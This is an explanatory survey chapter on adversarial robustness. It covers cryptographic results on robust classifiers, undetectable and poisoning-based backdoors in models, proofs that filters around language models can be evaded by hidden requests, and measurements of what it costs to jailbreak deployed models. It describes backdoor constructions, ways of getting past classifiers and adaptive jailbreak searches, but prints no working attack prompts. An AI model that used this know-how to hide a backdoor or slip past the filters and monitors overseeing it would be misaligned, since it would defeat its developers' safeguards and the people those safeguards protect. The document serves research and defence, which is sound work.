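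Experiments show that people aren't completely immune to adversarial pictures. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed people pictures altered to fool several networks at once, each for less than a tenth of a second. The alterations made people more likely to choose the wrong label. With so little time, people might have had no chance to correct a first impression. But in 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues found an effect without a strict time limit. They showed people two altered versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 of 255 brightness levels.

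Slightly preferring one picture to another is a much smaller failure than confidently calling a dog a cat. But the preference suggests that some patterns that fool networks also carry a little meaning for people, as Ilyas and colleagues' account of adversarial examples would predict.

A larger gap in the evidence is that nobody has attacked people the way researchers attack networks. An attacker can't compute the gradient of a person's visual system, so these experiments used pictures designed to fool machines. In tests of a defence, these would count only as transferred attacks, and a search aimed directly at human vision might do much better. Tsipras and colleagues also note that models beat people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using fragile patterns that people ignore. The same tradeoff between accuracy and robustness may therefore apply to human vision.

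Transferred attacks still allow a fair comparison, because people and deployed models can be shown the same pictures. Leading models usually failed to recognise the people in Zhang and colleagues' altered portraits, which still looked like those people to a human viewer. This is good evidence that vision can be much more robust than it is in today's models. But the comparison doesn't measure how robust people would be against an attacker who could search for their weaknesses directly.

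## Does limited computing power favour the attacker or the defender?

Nobody has proved that limited computing power favours either the attacker or the defender in the tasks people use models for. It can hurt either side, because a robust model or an adversarial example may exist that no one can find in a reasonable time. Researchers have proved that both things happen, but only in tasks they designed for the purpose. Most of the proofs assume that some problem from cryptography has no efficient algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

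### Robust models that are hard to find

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four reasons why every known classifier might be vulnerable. A robust classifier may not exist, finding one may take too much data, finding one may take too much computing, or researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet. They argued that data is unlikely to be the main obstacle. If a list of K candidates contains a robust classifier, the number of examples needed to pick out a good one grows only with the logarithm of K. For 2^3,072 candidates, that number is roughly proportional to 3,072, but checking the candidates one by one would take far too long to be practical.

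They then built a task that a linear classifier learns easily and that has a robust classifier, but that no efficient "statistical query" algorithm can learn robustly. Such algorithms learn from averages over the data rather than from individual examples, and include most standard training methods. Later that year, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended the result to all efficient algorithms under a standard cryptographic assumption.

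*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) gives a short description of this second task, which uses a pseudorandom generator. The generator stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can tell from a truly random string. Suppose it stretches 128 bits to 256.

- An input of class 0 is a 0 followed by 256 bits from the generator.
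- An input of class 1 is a 1 followed by 256 truly random bits.

The first bit reveals the label, so ordinary learning is trivial. If an attacker always sets that bit to 0, the classifier must tell pseudorandom bits from random ones, which is assumed to be infeasible. A robust classifier still exists, because the generator can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^256 possible strings, so a random string is almost never one of its outputs, and anyone who knows a secret number, called a trapdoor, can recognise those outputs quickly. However, no efficient learner can work out the trapdoor from the training data.

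Degwekar and colleagues noticed that the trapdoor works only on unaltered outputs. If the attacker may have changed other bits too, the classifier has to try undoing every possible change, and there are about nine billion ways to change five bits out of 256. They used error-correcting codes to build tasks without this weakness. In one, an efficient classifier tolerates changes to an eighth of the bits, but no efficient learner can find a classifier that beats guessing under attack. This result assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, which is about the weakest assumption in cryptography.

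Degwekar and colleagues doubt that classifying photographs is a task with an efficient robust classifier but no efficient way to learn one. Their reason is a converse they proved, that any such task can be turned into a one-way function, and sometimes into a weak form of public-key encryption. They would be very surprised if classifying photographs led to a new encryption scheme, so they lean towards the view that the right learning algorithm has yet to be found. This is an argument from plausibility, and the converse relies on a demanding definition of "hard", in which a single efficient attacker defeats every efficient learner. Milder obstacles could therefore exist without producing any cryptography.

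Results on CIFAR-10 support the same conclusion. Training makes no progress on the constructed tasks, but on CIFAR-10 adversarial training has reached a robust accuracy of 74%, compared with 10% for guessing. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human-level robustness would take an enormous amount of computing, but their estimate is for one training method and doesn't prove that every method would need that much.

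### Backdoors that no test reveals

A defender who outsources training faces a different problem. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires a company to train a loan classifier. The company returns an accurate model with a backdoor. Using a secret key, the company can slightly alter any application, for instance by changing the last digits of the loan amount, so that the classifier approves it.

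One of their constructions can add a backdoor to any model using digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored model behaves like the original unless part of the input is a valid signature of the rest. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the two models differ, so no feasible amount of testing would reveal the backdoor to the bank. Someone who reads the model's code might still notice the part that checks signatures.

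In another construction, which survives even that, the company runs the agreed training algorithm on the bank's own data and tampers only with the random numbers. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, no efficient inspection of the weights can reveal the backdoor. But the proof covers only networks with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random and not trained. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor could survive the further training that ordinary networks go through. *Lecture 17* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), a set of notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, still describes backdoors of this kind as known only for a limited class of models.

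Suppose someone invents a training method that always produces robust models. A backdoored copy could look exactly like one of them even though every input has an adversarial example. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a significant obstacle to certifying robustness. It is certainly an obstacle to testing for robustness, but it is less of an obstacle to certifying it. A sound verifier can never certify a picture that has an adversarial example within the certified radius. If it certifies most pictures for honestly trained models and fails on the backdoored one, the failure reveals the backdoor. So a backdoor can stay hidden from someone with the weights only if it needs larger changes than an efficient verifier can certify, or if the honest models are robust in a way that no efficient verifier can prove. The best adversarially trained networks may well be robust in that way.

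Randomized smoothing also neutralises some backdoors, since it makes no assumptions about the classifier it averages. It fails if the backdoor uses a change much larger than the noise, and a trainer who knows the noise level can design one that does. Alam and Saalmann add that a trainer could corrupt the whole neighbourhood of one chosen input, so that the vote there is wrong from the start.

A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Alam and Saalmann give the example of a calculator rigged to get a few sums wrong. To add x and y safely without entering that sum, a user can pick a random number r, have the calculator compute (x + r) + (y − r), repeat this many times with new random numbers, and take the most common answer. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) extends this method to models whose true labels come close to a linear function or a polynomial. It also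 proves that when the labels have no structure, a defender who can only query the model gains nothing over learning from scratch. It is not known whether natural language has any usable structure of this kind.

Many real attackers can't choose the weights or the random numbers and can only slip bad examples into the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a backdoor planted only through the labels of such examples can't have this kind of protection. If training on labelled examples installs the secret trigger, a defender with as many examples can learn the trigger efficiently in the same way. The attacker can't avoid this by choosing a trigger that is too hard to learn, because training wouldn't install it.

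Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With an easy secret key, the attacker's success and the defender's success at reconstructing the trigger rose together, but with a cryptographically hard key both stayed at chance. The theorem assumes the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, and obtaining them may be the hardest part in practice.

### Attacks that are hard to find

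Computationally hard problems can also protect the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) starts with any classifier that has adversarial examples and changes the task.

1. Every input now comes with a short digital signature of its contents.
2. The new classifier checks the signature first and rejects the input if it is invalid.
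3. If the signature is valid, the old classifier labels the input as before.

An attacker who alters the contents needs a signature for the altered version, and forging one is infeasible. An attacker with unlimited computing power could try every possible signature until one worked. Adversarial examples therefore exist, and they are close to the original because signatures are short, but no efficient attacker can find them.

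In this form, the classifier needs a public key that doesn't come with the training data, and only the holder of the secret key can produce new examples. Garg and colleagues fix both problems by generating a new key pair for every input and attaching the public key. An attacker might then substitute their own key, so Garg and colleagues encode the public key with an error-correcting code, which means replacing it would take a bigger change than the attacker is allowed to make. They also built a task in which the classifier must label every input. The classifier's error is close to zero against efficient attackers and about one-half against attackers with unlimited computing power.

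None of this makes a practical model safer. The protection comes entirely from the signature, and the underlying classifier is as fragile as before. Street signs and most photographs don't come signed. In the final version, anyone can create keys, so an attacker who composes an input from scratch can sign it. The scheme only protects against attackers who have to stay close to a signed original, and few real attackers face that constraint.

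Garg and colleagues say it remains open whether practical tasks such as image classification could have robustness of this kind. They proved that if efficient attackers do noticeably worse than unlimited ones, the task must contain problems whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find, even in typical cases. Ordinary image classifiers show little sign of such problems, since projected gradient descent often finds adversarial examples within a few dozen steps.

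### Limiting queries instead of computing

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, consider an attacker with unlimited computing power but a limited number of queries. The attacker knows the task and the training algorithm but not the training data. They define query complexity as the smallest number of queries that reliably lets this attacker cause at least half the errors that a white-box attacker could.

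Their general lower bound comes from counting. Each query gets a yes-or-no answer, so q queries can lead the attacker to at most 2^q different plans of attack. Suppose any one plan works against at most a share p of the classifiers that training might have produced. To succeed with probability 1 − κ, the attacker needs

q ≥ log₂( (1 − κ) / p )

If p is one in a million and κ is 1%, that is 20 queries. A defender therefore benefits from a decision boundary that is hard to predict.

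In one example, two classes of points lie on two parallel lines. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, has a jagged boundary that depends on where every example happened to fall. The number of queries an attacker needs grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. A linear classifier on the same task has a straight boundary, and an attacker can locate two points on it by repeated halving, however much training data there was. For the network with squared activations that Gilmer and colleagues trained on two spheres, Głuch and Urbanke use a simplified model to argue that the number of queries grows at least in proportion to the dimension d. They expect about d² queries to be enough. With 500 dimensions, that suggests an attacker needs between hundreds and hundreds of thousands of queries.

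The proven lower bound on the number of queries an attacker needs is tiny at realistic error rates. For a broad class of learning algorithms, the bound is log₂(η / 3Cδ), where δ is the ordinary error rate, η is the error rate under the best white-box attack, and C is a constant that measures how evenly the errors are spread. With C = 1 and η = 50%, the bound is about 64 queries at an ordinary error rate of 10^−20, and fewer than two at 6%.

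A more basic reason to doubt that query limits protect today's models is that attacks transfer between networks. Without querying the target, an attacker can use public models to work out a plan that succeeds against a large share of the classifiers that training might produce. This makes p large in the formula, so the bound is close to zero. Głuch and Urbanke say that much more work is needed and hope for defences that would force an attacker to make a number of queries exponential in d.

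### Detecting attacks

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that noticing a suspicious picture is closer in difficulty to labelling it correctly than it seems. Given a detector robust to changes of size ε, he builds a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2.

1. Run the detector on the picture. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the picture, search everything within ε/2 for a picture that it accepts, and use the label of that one.

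The search must succeed because the original picture is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Any picture the search finds is at most ε from the original, and a robust detector never gives a wrong label within that distance. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The search is computationally infeasible for a real neural network, so the result doesn't provide a usable classifier. Tramèr instead uses it to test whether the claimed results for detectors are plausible. The construction needs no extra training data, and he argues that a lack of data has limited robustness more than a lack of computing power has. If a detector has 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, as claimed, then a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 must exist, when the best known figure without extra data was about 79%. Of 14 published detectors,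 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any in existence, and later attacks completely broke many of these detectors.

The reduction ignores computing time, so an efficient detector might exist even where an efficient robust classifier does not. Tramèr points out that the hardness results of Bubeck and colleagues therefore don't carry over to detectors.

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compare detecting an attack with mitigating it, which means answering correctly despite the attack, when both attacker and defender have limited resources. For classification, they prove that one is possible exactly when the other is. For tasks with many acceptable answers, such as generating text, they construct a case where mitigation is possible but detection is not, assuming that several advanced cryptographic tools exist.

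*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) gives an example in which a defender needs computing power at the time of answering to resist an attack. The task is a long calculation whose steps nobody can skip or run in parallel. A question gives the state of the calculation at some point, and a right answer is any state far enough beyond it. Half the questions are encrypted, so the defender can't see how far along those are. A fixed model can draw on little more than the work done in training, so the attacker keeps feeding its answers back as new questions until it fails, then submits the question it failed on in encrypted form. A defender that computes after the question arrives can carry the calculation forward without decrypting the state, so it answers correctly but never learns that the question was an attack.

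This supports the idea that extra computing when a system answers can make it more robust, as in OpenAI's experiments with reasoning models. But it is weak evidence about those models, because this defence doesn't use the trained model when it answers.

For classification, Gluch and colleagues also proved that once one side has roughly the square of the other's computing power, there is either one attack that beats every weaker defender or one defence that withstands every weaker attacker. The theorem doesn't determine which of these holds for a given task, and both guarantees are modest. With one choice of constants, the attack need only cause errors on 10% of its inputs. The defence may misclassify up to 25% of attacked inputs, or more if the rate at which it flags them differs from its normal rate by 0.005 percentage points.

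### Filters for language models

Companies often put a filter around a language model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves two main limits on filters that can't look inside the model. Both proofs assume that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle lets someone quickly seal a message that takes a set amount of computing time to open, even with extra machines.

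Their theorem on prompts says that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there exist a model and a source of prompts that make it produce harmful output, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. The harmful request is hidden in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not.

The theorem on answers is stronger in one respect. For every model, there is a second model of similar speed whose answers are harmful by some standard, but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's answers. This holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model.

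The theorem on prompts assumes that the filter is weaker than the model. Ball and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that a filter as powerful as the model could replace the model, and would itself need aligning. Few companies would also want to double the cost of each answer. If the model cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key, any efficient filter fails, even one as powerful as the model, under more ordinary cryptographic assumptions.

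Both theorems show only that such models exist. The model in the proof about prompts looks for puzzles hidden in ordinary-looking text and solves them, and Ball and colleagues accept that this may be contrived. There is no reason to expect a deployed model to do this unless someone trained it to. An attacker who wants an ordinary model to decode a hidden request usually has to put the decoding instructions in the prompt, where the filter can read them too. The theorem about prompts is therefore most relevant to models from untrusted developers, where it adds to the case against relying on outside tests.

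Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses that look artificial often turn out to be real. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a seemingly contrived flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain. The warning is fair, but one example doesn't show how often this happens.

Attackers have already exploited a milder version of the problem, getting past Anthropic's first classifiers by having the model disguise its answers. The theorems don't apply to the probe in Anthropic's newer system, because they cover only filters without access to the model's internals. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from filters that lack this access.

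The theorem on answers has less bearing on harms such as weapons instructions, because its proof chooses what counts as harmful as well as constructing the model. In the proof, an answer is harmful because of a hidden message that no efficient algorithm can find. If a novice can read and follow weapons instructions, a filter can read them too. The theorem is more relevant to harm that nobody can recognise from the text alone, such as Ball and colleagues' example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client. A filter might miss that harm even if the model hid nothing.

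## What does it cost to break a deployed model, and can a minimum be measured?

Breaking a deployed language model can cost less than $100 or take a hundred hours of skilled work, depending on the model and the subject. All such figures are upper limits on the minimum, because a cheaper or faster attack may exist. So far, researchers can set a minimum only for one particular kind of attacker.

The effort needed to break a model matters because nobody can yet prove that no prompt will get weapons instructions out of it, and the proven minimums for the number of queries an attack needs are tiny at realistic error rates. Similarly, nobody proves that a safe can't be opened, so testing laboratories rate it by how many minutes it resists people with a stated set of tools. A developer can also compare the effort an attack takes with what its expected attackers can do. A safeguard that takes a specialist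 a week to break may be good enough against an impulsive amateur but useless against a government.

Researchers measure cost in several units, and each leaves something out.

| Unit | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars | the bill for using the model | building the tools, and the attacker's own time |
| Queries | how often the attacker must contact the model, and so how many chances the developer has to notice | the price and length of each query |
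| Expert hours | skilled labour | the years it took to acquire the skill |
| Bounty | the reward that gets skilled people to look for a break and report it | people who would rather keep or sell what they find |
| Success after k attempts | how quickly persistence pays | whether a real attacker's attempts would resemble the test's |

A system can look much harder to break when attacks are measured in queries than when they are measured in money. An attack may need hundreds of thousands of queries and still be cheap, because a program sends them and the developer charges little for each. Whoever finds a jailbreak first also bears most of the cost. Anyone they share it with can use it for almost nothing until the developer patches it.

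### FAR.AI's price list

The most detailed attempt to price attacks on models comes from FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested whether the flagship models of four companies would help in five domains: cyberattacks, chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, and explosive weapons.

Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public papers, code and forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own, and the others add to the request, disguise it or follow it up. The techniques combine into more than 100 million attacks, so the researchers tested two samples. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, spread evenly over the 23 basic techniques. An experienced red-teamer (someone who tests systems by attacking them) assembled another 500, also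 spread evenly, using the additions that tend to work.

The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each domain, and had three stages.

1. Try every combination on 8 requests from each domain. It goes forward in a domain if it works on at least 4 of them.
2. Try the survivors on 24 new requests from that domain. They go forward if they work on at least half.
3. Try the remaining combinations on all 72 requests. Any that work on at least 75% count as universal jailbreaks for that model and domain.

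Trying all 1,500 combinations on all 360 requests would have taken 540,000 attempts per model, while the first stage took 60,000. Screening on so few requests loses little, because a combination that works on 75% of requests would fail the first stage less than 3% of the time.

An answer counted as a success only if it passed three automatic graders. They checked whether the model had complied, whether the answer was relevant, and whether it included at least half the items on a list of harmful details.

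| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided ones | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | reported as above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | reported as above $14,200 |

The jailbreaks in the table are universal in at least one domain, not in all five. Neither Grok 4.5 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro had a universal jailbreak for biological weapons, where companies seem to have worked hardest.

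Expert-guided combinations were universal far more often than random ones. The shares were 77% and 6% on Grok 4.5, and 46% and 2% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both samples worked best against the same models and domains, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently rather than finding new ones.

The two models that held up did so in different ways. When Timm and colleagues sent the harmful requests without any jailbreak, Claude Fable 5's outer filters blocked every one before the model began to answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's filters blocked most of the requests about biology and cyberattacks. They blocked few of the requests on other topics, but the model itself refused all of those that got through.

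### The cost formula

The $58 and $278 are simple averages, the money spent on a model divided by the number of jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one jailbreak and can stop there. Timm and colleagues therefore also derived a formula for the expected cost of finding the first one, for an attacker who tries combinations one by one. In slightly simplified notation it is

expected cost = c × [ 8 + s × (103 − 8) ] × (V / W) × R

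- **c** is the average price of one attempt, which depends on how much text goes in and out and what the developer charges for it.
- **The square bracket** is the average number of attempts spent on each combination. The attacker first tries it on 8 requests. With probability s it passes, and the attacker then tests it on 103 requests in all to be sure it is reliable. A sample of 103 is just large enough to accept a combination that works 85% of the time in four cases out of five, while accepting one that works only 75% of the time in no more than one case in twenty.
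- **V / W** is the number of combinations the attacker expects to go through. V is the number in the pool. W adds up, over the whole pool, each combination's chance of passing both the short test and the long one. Middling combinations count for little. One that worked on 75% of requests in the study has only a little over a one-in-three chance of passing the long test.
- **R** corrects for near-copies. If ten successful combinations have nothing in common, R is 1. If all ten are the same trick, R is 10 and the cost is the same as if only one had worked.

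Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, a tenth of the combinations pass the short test, W is 20 in a pool of 1,000, and R is 1.5. The attacker then makes 17.5 attempts per combination and expects to go through 50 combinations, so the cost is 0.10 × 17.5 × 50 × 1.5, or about $131.

The correction for near-copies is debatable. If ten combinations in this pool work, someone drawing at random will find one equally fast whether or not the ten resemble each other. The correction makes more sense as a guess about attackers with other pools, who may not have the trick the near-copies share.

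By the formula, breaking Grok 4.5 costs $102 to $206 in the four domains where it broke, and breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $307 to $581. These figures depend heavily on how the attacker works. Without the short test, the costs on Grok 4.5 rise to between $719 and $954. The order of the domains can also change. The launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a simple average of $24 for cyberattacks on Grok 4.5 and calls this its weakest domain, but the formula makes it the most expensive of the four. The order of the models, however, stayed the same under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried.

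### How firm is the $14,200 floor?

A search that finds nothing still gives some information. Suppose a share p of the combinations in the pool are universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5. The chance that 1,000 random draws miss all of them is (1 − p)^1000. The largest p that leaves a 5% chance of missing them all is given by

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

Statisticians call the general version the rule of three. After n tries without a success, the success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, where the 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996) rounded up. Here the rate is below 0.3%, so an attacker who draws from the same pool will need at least 334 draws on average.

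That still allows for up to 300,000 working attacks, which is 0.3% of 100 million. The figure of 334 draws is also only an average. If the true rate were exactly 0.3%, an attacker would have a 39% chance of succeeding within half that many draws. Timm and colleagues write that they are 95% confident an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200. That claim is too strong even for an attacker who draws at random.

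The dollar figure is even less reliable. The method sets W to 3 when no universal jailbreak is found. If almost nothing passes the short test, the formula gives 8 × 334, or about 2,670 attempts, which would cost $14,200 only if each attempt cost more than $5. The random search on Grok 4.5 cost about $3,650 in total (63 jailbreaks at $58 each) and took at least 40,000 attempts, so each attempt cost less than 10 cents. At that price, the formula's floor for biology on Grok 4.5 would be about $240, or about $3,100 if every combination had gone on to the long test. The published floor is $14,200 for all four models, whether or not the attacker uses the short test. It looks like one common cap rather than a measurement of each model, so the count of zero universal jailbreaks is the more reliable finding.

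Grading errors add more doubt. When people checked 600 answers, they found that the automatic graders had missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold. In biology the graders missed a third, so even a perfect jailbreak would score about 67%. But the misses can't be spread that evenly, because ten expert-guided combinations passed the biology threshold on the older Grok 4.3. People found no successes among the 100 answers they checked from each of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. By the rule of three, that puts the success rate of a single attempt on each of those models below about 3%.

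A bigger problem is that the rule of three applies only to an attacker who draws from the same pool in the same way. When one person's experience guided the selection instead of chance, the share of universal jailbreaks on Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 2% to 46%. Timm and colleagues also excluded every attack that learns from the target's responses, because such attacks were too expensive to run on this scale. They acknowledge that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress.

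Other tests suggest that the exclusion matters. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most of the attacks, and fixed disguises almost never worked. The successes came mainly from attacks that adapted over several rounds. In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, the attack success rate rose from 2.2% with a single message to 11.2% over several on Claude Opus 4.5, and from 2.7% to 24.7% on GPT-5.4. Three Amazon models, however, were harder to break over several messages than with one.

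*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attack by the UK AI Security Institute on classifiers deployed in late 2025. In one case the attack cost $330 and took 660,000 queries, though it followed months of research and used accounts exempt from bans. The classifiers protected an older model than the ones FAR.AI tested, so the result doesn't rule out a minimum cost for breaking Claude Fable 5, but it shows that a search that learns can be cheap to run even against a defence that had withstood thousands of hours of human attacks.

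The $330 is a poor guide to what most attackers would pay, because it leaves out the months of research. The number of queries may be the greater obstacle. Each query cost only about a twentieth of a cent, but many triggered the classifier, and on ordinary accounts the developer would probably have noticed and banned the attacker. Davies and colleagues therefore recommend that developers look for suspicious patterns across many queries as well as judging each one separately. A banned attacker would also have to pay for new accounts, which none of these dollar figures include.

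### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also records how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart. On the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for biological misuse. The second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

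The improvement was uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent models, and the same model was often much easier to break on subjects other than biology. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. In data from a public contest, a model's score on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much work each company puts into its defences.

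The latest published figure appears to be six hours, for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks in spring 2026. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious request in the test, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

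A failed random search may reveal little, as comparing this result with FAR.AI's shows. At the end of June, Timm and colleagues tried their 1,500 combinations on GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak in any domain, including cyberattacks. OpenAI's updates may have fixed the vulnerability by then, so the results don't contradict each other. But even at $500 an hour, six hours of expert work costs $3,000, far less than $14,200.

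Expert hours are also an imperfect measure of how hard a model is to break. One expert's time on one model is a single sample, and another expert might have had the decisive idea sooner or never. AISI's experts also bring tools and experience from earlier tests, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. The 10 minutes it took to break the weaker model is a better guide to how long a novice would need, because anyone could have looked up the same jailbreak.

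Companies now use automated attacks to find weaknesses before outsiders do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes strengthening GPT-5.6's safeguards against universal jailbreaks found through intensive automated red-teaming. The changes should require more effort from attackers who use similar methods, but the findings also suggest that such methods could produce universal jailbreaks against a major company's safeguards.

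### Trying again

A low success rate per attempt is little comfort if the attacker can keep trying. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a company that also runs jailbreaking contests, gives GPT-6.2 Astra a 1.4% chance of breaking in one attempt at getting help with chemical weapons. For biological weapons the figure is 2.9%. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

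1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 51%. If each has a 2.9% chance, it is 77%. Success here means a single break, which is much less than a universal jailbreak.

Real attempts aren't independent. Suppose one attack in fifty works 70% of the time and the others never work, so the average success rate is 1.4%. Someone who picks a new attack at random for each of 50 attempts has a 51% chance of at least one success, but repeating a single randomly chosen attack 50 times gives only a 2% chance, because 98% of the attacks never work.

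Attackers can improve by learning from earlier attempts, and Jain and colleagues' attacker did far better when it could see its own. Bans and patches help the defender, since later attempts may never reach the model or may meet a stronger safeguard.

Attackers also differ greatly. Gray Swan reports that 4,508 contestants made 5.7 million attempts, 2.8% of which succeeded. That averages more than 1,200 attempts per person. If everyone had made about that many, each with the same chance of success, practically all the contestants would have succeeded at least once. Only 1,179 did. Many of the others probably gave up early, but differences in skill must explain part of the gap.

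Getting a deployed model to give a harmful answer sometimes takes no skill. Timm and colleagues sent each of their requests to each model ten times without any jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of the 180 technical requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each did so for one request, and Claude Fable 5 did so for none.

When requests differ in difficulty, success tends to grow more slowly than the formula for independent attempts predicts. The easy requests break early and the hard ones remain. If every request had the same success rate p, the share still unbroken after k attempts would be (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially. Now suppose that p varies and that the share of requests with a rate below x is roughly proportional to x^b when x is small. Averaging over the requests gives

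share still unbroken after k attempts ≈ A / k^b

where A is a constant. This is a power law. Suppose half the requests are still unbroken after 50 attempts. With one shared success rate, about 0.1% would remain after 500 attempts. Under a power law with b = 0.5, about 16% would. John Hughes and colleagues reported a curve of roughly this kind in 2024, when they sampled large numbers of random variations on harmful requests.

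A power law lets a tester use a few hundred attempts to estimate how successful thousands would be, as long as the pattern continues. It also means that an average success rate can make the hardest requests look easier than they are and obscure the few that succeed almost at once.

Forecasting a failure that has never appeared in testing is harder. By the rule of three, it takes about three million clean tests to show that a failure happens less than once in a million queries. In 2025 Erik Jones and colleagues proposed a shortcut. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, even if it is too small for such an answer to turn up in practice. They then extrapolate from how the largest of these probabilities grows as they add queries. If the largest is 0.01% among 100 queries and 0.1% among 1,000, it might reach 1% among 10,000.

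The forecast can warn a developer about failures that will appear only once millions of people use a model. But it assumes that future queries will resemble the test queries, and an attacker looks for queries that don't. It therefore has the same weakness as the rule of three when used to set a minimum attack cost.

### Does a jailbroken model still work as well?

A jailbreak is less useful to an attacker if it makes the model less capable. Kristina Nikolić and colleagues named this loss of ability the "jailbreak tax" in 2025. FAR.AI's graders checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were correct, so some of the $58 jailbreaks may produce detailed but incorrect answers. If the jailbreak tax were large and dependable, developers could count it as part of the cost of an attack.

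Jailbreaking can make a model perform worse, but tests on newer models suggest that stronger models lose less. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 jailbreaks to five of Anthropic's models and gave them multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it was allowed to reason at length.

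Much of the difference comes from jailbreaks that encode the question. Smaller models often failed to decode it, while larger ones decoded it and still had the capacity to answer. Reasoning suffered more than recall, with an average loss across all models of 21.8% on the test that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least.

Attackers can also choose an attack that reduces the model's ability less than average. Some elaborate codes got past Anthropic's classifiers more than half the time but reduced the model's ability by about a third. AISI's automated attack got past the classifiers 92% to 100% of the time and reduced Opus 4.6's score by only about 2%. Zhu and colleagues found no sign that stronger versions of this attack did more damage to the model's answers. They conclude that developers of leading models shouldn't count on a meaningful loss of ability when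 arguing that a model is safe.

That advice seems sound, but the tax may remain for long tasks. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right 95% of the time, and a jailbreak lowers that rate by 7.7%, to about 88%. If the steps are independent, its chance of getting ten in a row right falls from 60% to 27%. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave an agent task to a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training, and a selection of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average.

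## Is worst-case robustness the right measure of a defence?

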